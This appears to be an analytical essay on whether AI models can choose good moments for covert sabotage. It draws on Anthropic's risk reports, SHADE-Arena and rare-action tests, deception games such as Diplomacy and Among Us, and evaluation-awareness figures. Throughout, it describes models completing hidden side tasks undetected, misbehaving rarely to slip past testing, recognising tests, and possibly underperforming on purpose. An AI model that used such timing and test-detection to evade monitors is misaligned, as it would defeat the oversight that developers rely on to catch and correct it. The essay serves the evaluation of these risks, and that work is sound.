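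The instruction clearly made the model less ready to act, because it attempted fewer tasks in both sets. Whether the model could tell which tasks to attempt is much less clear. Suppose a set has 100 tasks, and the model would succeed on 20 of them if it tried them all. When told to be careful, it attempts only 30. The table shows three possible results.

| How the model chooses its 30 tasks | Successes | Success rate | Hit rate, H | False-alarm rate, F | d′ |
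|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can partly tell which will succeed | 12 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| It chooses at random | 6 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| It tends to choose the wrong ones | 3 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.34 | −0.6 |

Caution should raise the success rate above the original 20% if the model can discriminate at all, and otherwise leave it unchanged. On Minimal-LinuxBench the rate fell, as in the bottom row. The model may have been confident about the wrong tasks, or there may have been too few attempts to measure the rate accurately. Trying to be careful might also have made it worse at the tasks, which would be a failure of execution. Anthropic's update doesn't include the numbers needed to calculate d′ for either set.

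The SHADE-Arena result is more favourable to the model, but Anthropic reported the best of several wordings, which makes a coincidence more likely. Suppose a set has 20 tasks, one of which is easy, and the model picks one at random under each of five wordings. There is about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) that it picks the easy task at least once. If a tester reported only the wording that led to that choice, the model would appear to have good judgement.

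However, a success rate of 35% doesn't prove that the model chose badly. If no task in the set offered a better chance, the model chose as well as it could and its failures were due to execution. Testers could check this by first having the model attempt every task many times to measure its success rate on each, then letting it choose and comparing its choices with the best ones available.

Minimal-LinuxBench deserves more weight in one respect, because Anthropic thinks it is closer to how the company uses the model. Still, the two results conflict, so they are a poor basis for judging whether Mythos Preview can choose the right moment to act.

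### What Anthropic concluded

A saboteur that can't recognise good moments could instead act very rarely and hope to escape notice. Anthropic tested whether models could perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Some could under artificial conditions, but none could in more realistic ones, where they stopped taking the action altogether. Mythos Preview did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When the models' own procedures called for the action, they often reconsidered, which looks more like reluctance than inability. Further training might remove that reluctance.

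Anthropic considers these results "some evidence" that Mythos Preview can't reliably judge which opportunities for covert action are good. It considers them, together with its tests of secret-keeping and unwritten reasoning, moderately strong evidence that the model couldn't reliably perform complex covert tasks. The company therefore has moderate confidence that it would detect the actions that most of its sabotage scenarios require.

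There is therefore stronger evidence that the model would make some mistake in a complex covert task than that it would choose a bad moment to act. A developer could reasonably rely on the broader claim while putting little weight on timing alone.

Anthropic acknowledges that its tests didn't closely match the sabotage it was worried about. Two other limitations could have made the model look less capable than it is. The test instructions contained the secret, so the model might have been more likely to reveal it than if it had a hidden aim of its own. Anthropic also didn't train the model on the specific tasks. It tried to improve the instructions for SHADE-Arena and tested a version of the model that refused fewer harmful requests, but neither step significantly increased how often the model succeeded undetected.

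The 35% figure is more reassuring for harms that require several undetected actions. If each action had a 35% chance of going undetected, a plan that needed three in a row would succeed only about 4% of the time, but a plan that needed one would succeed 35% of the time, which is far too often to support an inability argument about a catastrophe. The figure comes from a test, and the rate for real sabotage may be much higher or lower.

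### Two reports, two standards

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded a poor result by Claude Opus 4.6 on a related test, *Subversion Strategy*. The test measures whether a model can misbehave rarely enough that it doesn't happen during testing, but often enough that it happens at least once in wider use. Anthropic had no confidence in the value of the results and judged the model clearly "under-elicited", meaning that the testers hadn't drawn out what it could do.

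Anthropic was discarding evidence in its own favour, since a poor result would have supported its case that the model was safe. In April it instead counted Mythos Preview's poor results as evidence that that model lacked the ability, though with caveats.

The difference is partly justified. In April, Anthropic had read many transcripts of the test of rare actions and had an explanation for the model's low score. It had also tried seriously to improve performance on SHADE-Arena. But it reports trying only different instructions for careful and decisive action itself. The February standard is safer, because new instructions alone may not show how well a model can time its actions.

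The February report based its inability argument mainly on other evidence. In SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 completed hidden tasks undetected 18% of the time when it could reason in writing, and 16% when it couldn't. Anthropic concluded that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would be overwhelmingly likely to be caught. That conclusion is sound for a model that acts repeatedly, since five successes in a row at 18% would happen only about once in 5,000 tries, but it is weaker for a model that acts once. The test also measured only how well the model carried out hidden tasks that someone else had chosen.

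Anthropic notes that this test had no human scores for comparison and no clear threshold for concern. The 18% also can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 3.8%, because the 3.8% covers only runs with long reasoning.

Another reason Anthropic doubted that Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals was that the model sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it could have used or deleted files by accident. Such a model would probably slip up if it had to hide its goals through large numbers of tests and monitored conversations. But these mistakes are weak evidence that it couldn't commit one simple act of sabotage, because even a careless employee can do harm when nobody is looking.

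None of the 16 staff Anthropic surveyed thought that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it had persistent trouble managing week-long tasks and understanding the organisation's priorities when making trade-offs. A saboteur who doesn't understand a company's priorities will struggle with selecting the experiment that matters most.

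This evidence comes from ordinary work, so it avoids some of the problems of artificial tests. But the model's tools may have caused part of the weakness. On one engineering test, new supporting software more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance, raising it well above the threshold Anthropic had set. Better tools might likewise help a model keep track of a company's priorities.

METR, which evaluates advanced AI models and their risks, had access to an unredacted version of the February report and other materials. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved it in places.

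### Games that reward betrayal

Some games are useful for studying timing because players can win by deceiving others at the right moment, and researchers can have a model play them repeatedly. In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. Promises aren't binding, so an ally can attack at any time.

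The best time to attack an ally depends on how likely the ally is to attack first. Suppose a player gains five points for attacking an ally at any time, one point for each further round of alliance, and nothing if the ally attacks first. If the ally has a 10% chance of attacking in the next round, waiting one round and then attacking is worth 0.9 × (1 + 5), or 5.4 points on average, so the player should wait. If the chance is 20%, waiting is worth only 4.8 points, so the player should attack now. The decision changes at a chance of one in six. A player who does the arithmetic correctly may therefore still attack at the wrong time after misjudging the ally's intentions.

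Meta's system Cicero combined a language model with a program that planned its moves. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022), Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% average of its opponents.

This doesn't mean that Cicero was good at timing betrayals. Meta designed it to send messages that matched the moves it was planning, but it could later change its plans and break a promise it had planned to keep. A player can also win at Diplomacy through better tactics, without misleading anyone.

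*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. In about two dozen further games, Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. An evaluator who looked only at its game results would have overestimated its ability to deceive.

Deception plays a larger role in the computer game Among Us. A few players are impostors, who try to kill the others without being identified. Players can vote at meetings to eject a suspect. An impostor who kills in front of a witness may soon be ejected, so a badly timed attempt can be the impostor's last in that game.

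Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play a text version of the game *Among Us*. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. These results are more relevant to sabotage than Cicero's, because an impostor can't win without misleading the other players. But an impostor can do well by choosing good moments to kill or by lying persuasively in meetings, and a rating based on wins doesn't separate the two skills.

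Researchers could use records of the games to separate good timing from skill at lying. For each moment when an impostor could have killed someone, they would note whether a witness was likely to see it. Killing would count as a hit if no witness was likely and as a false alarm if one was. The researchers could then calculate d′ to see whether a model that won more often had better timing or was only a better liar.

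Even a good score in Among Us would be limited evidence about sabotage. All the players know that there are impostors, whereas a company's staff may not suspect anything. The rules also define what counts as winning, while an agent in a company might have to work out which experiment matters, who will check it and what will happen if they find a mistake.

### The record from August to November 2026

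Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model called Model 2. Its argument about misalignment begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The April update had placed its results on timing under covert capabilities.

Anthropic's February report used the word "inability" in a heading, but its text said only that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding bad goals. The August claim is about a broader set of abilities, so the two aren't directly comparable, but both rest on a judgement about what a model probably can't do. A developer has to allow for the chance that this judgement is wrong.

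The August report lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. It also says that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the incidents Anthropic had disclosed by then, models attacked real organisations while misjudging what they were attacking, so the higher estimate is not evidence that the models had become better at choosing when to act.

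Another limitation is that models may recognise tests. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that models may understand human oversight better than researchers think. This would weaken the company's confidence that models can't exploit gaps in monitoring. Knowing when people are watching is part of selection, so a model that hid this knowledge in a test would seem worse at timing than it is.

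METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed.

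According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the report's methods but agrees that the risk is low. METR's agreement is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it adds little to the evidence on timing, because a reviewer working only from a report can't find out whether the models would have performed better in a more thorough test.

In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again assessed misalignment risk as "low". thezvi tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The post also quotes Anthropic's finding that, in a biology exercise, the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", including about which technical details mattered most. A model with that weakness might also misjudge which of a company's experiments matter, but biology is different enough that the finding is only weak evidence of this.

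The November results on recognising tests are more relevant. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic estimated these rates by examining the models' internal activity.

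An increase like this could mean that the model has become better at telling tests from real use, which would help a saboteur wait for a real opportunity. But all of the audit's scenarios are tests, so the 43% is only a hit rate. To measure discrimination, Anthropic would also need to know how often the model mistakes real work for a test. If that rate is 10%, d′ is about 1.1. If it is also 43%, d′ is zero, and the model is just quick to assume that it is being tested.

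In the incidents earlier in 2026, Anthropic's models mistook real systems for simulated ones. Those were different models in unusual circumstances, so the incidents don't show how often Mythos 5.2 makes the same mistake in ordinary work. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes what the model does. Without one, it is hard to say whether the higher figure should make people more worried about the model or only less confident in the audit.

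### Why an inability argument lapses

An inability argument based on poor timing no longer applies once a new model can time its actions well, even if the new model has the same goals. The developer then needs another reason to think the harm won't happen.

The developer may also lose some of its evidence about those goals, because a model with better timing makes fewer mistakes that would reveal a harmful aim. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such an aim. If the model has such an aim and poor timing, there is a 95% chance that someone will notice a failed attempt within a few months. When nobody does, the developer can lower its estimate to:

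(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose a successor has better timing, so that the chance of noticing a failed attempt is only 30%. After the same quiet months, the estimate is:

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

Better timing also makes an important attempt more likely to succeed. If a model with a harmful aim will eventually make one such attempt, and its chance of success rises from 10% to 50%, the overall chance of harm rises from about 0.06% to 3.6%. That is 65 times as high, even though the successor is no more likely than its predecessor to have a harmful aim. A developer that accounted only for the higher chance of success would estimate a fivefold increase instead of a 65-fold one.

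Anthropic's reports depend on capability limits in a similar way. In February, the company said these limits were central to many of its arguments, even where it didn't list them as a separate reason for reassurance. More often, it said, the limits made it confident that simple monitoring would be enough. If a model's timing improves, a developer may therefore have to lower its rating of a safeguard that hasn't changed.

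Developers can't easily predict when this will happen from a model's general ability. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6 overall, but it was worse at performing rare actions and at keeping a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic thought it was unlikely that the model had underperformed deliberately. If Anthropic is right, a more capable model isn't necessarily better at acting covertly, and developers also can't assume that a small general improvement will leave a model's timing unchanged.

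If a developer trains two models in much the same way and the first has behaved well in wide use, that is some evidence about the second model's goals. Anthropic uses this reasoning, but gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because that model was so much more capable than its predecessor. A model's inability to do something is weaker evidence about its successor, because developers are trying to make each new model more capable. Training for planning or negotiation could improve a model's timing even if nobody intended it to help with sabotage.

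The argument can also stop holding when the model hasn't changed. A user might tell the agent when to act, or a company might give it access to calendars it couldn't see before. A developer should therefore record which model, tools and working conditions its evidence covers, and repeat the tests when any of them changes in a way that could affect timing.

Repeating the tests may take a lot of work if the model is cautious. To have about 95% confidence that an agent's chance of success is below 1%, testers need roughly 300 independent attempts with no successes, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. If the agent acts on only one opportunity in 50, testers would have to present about 15,000 opportunities to see that many attempts.
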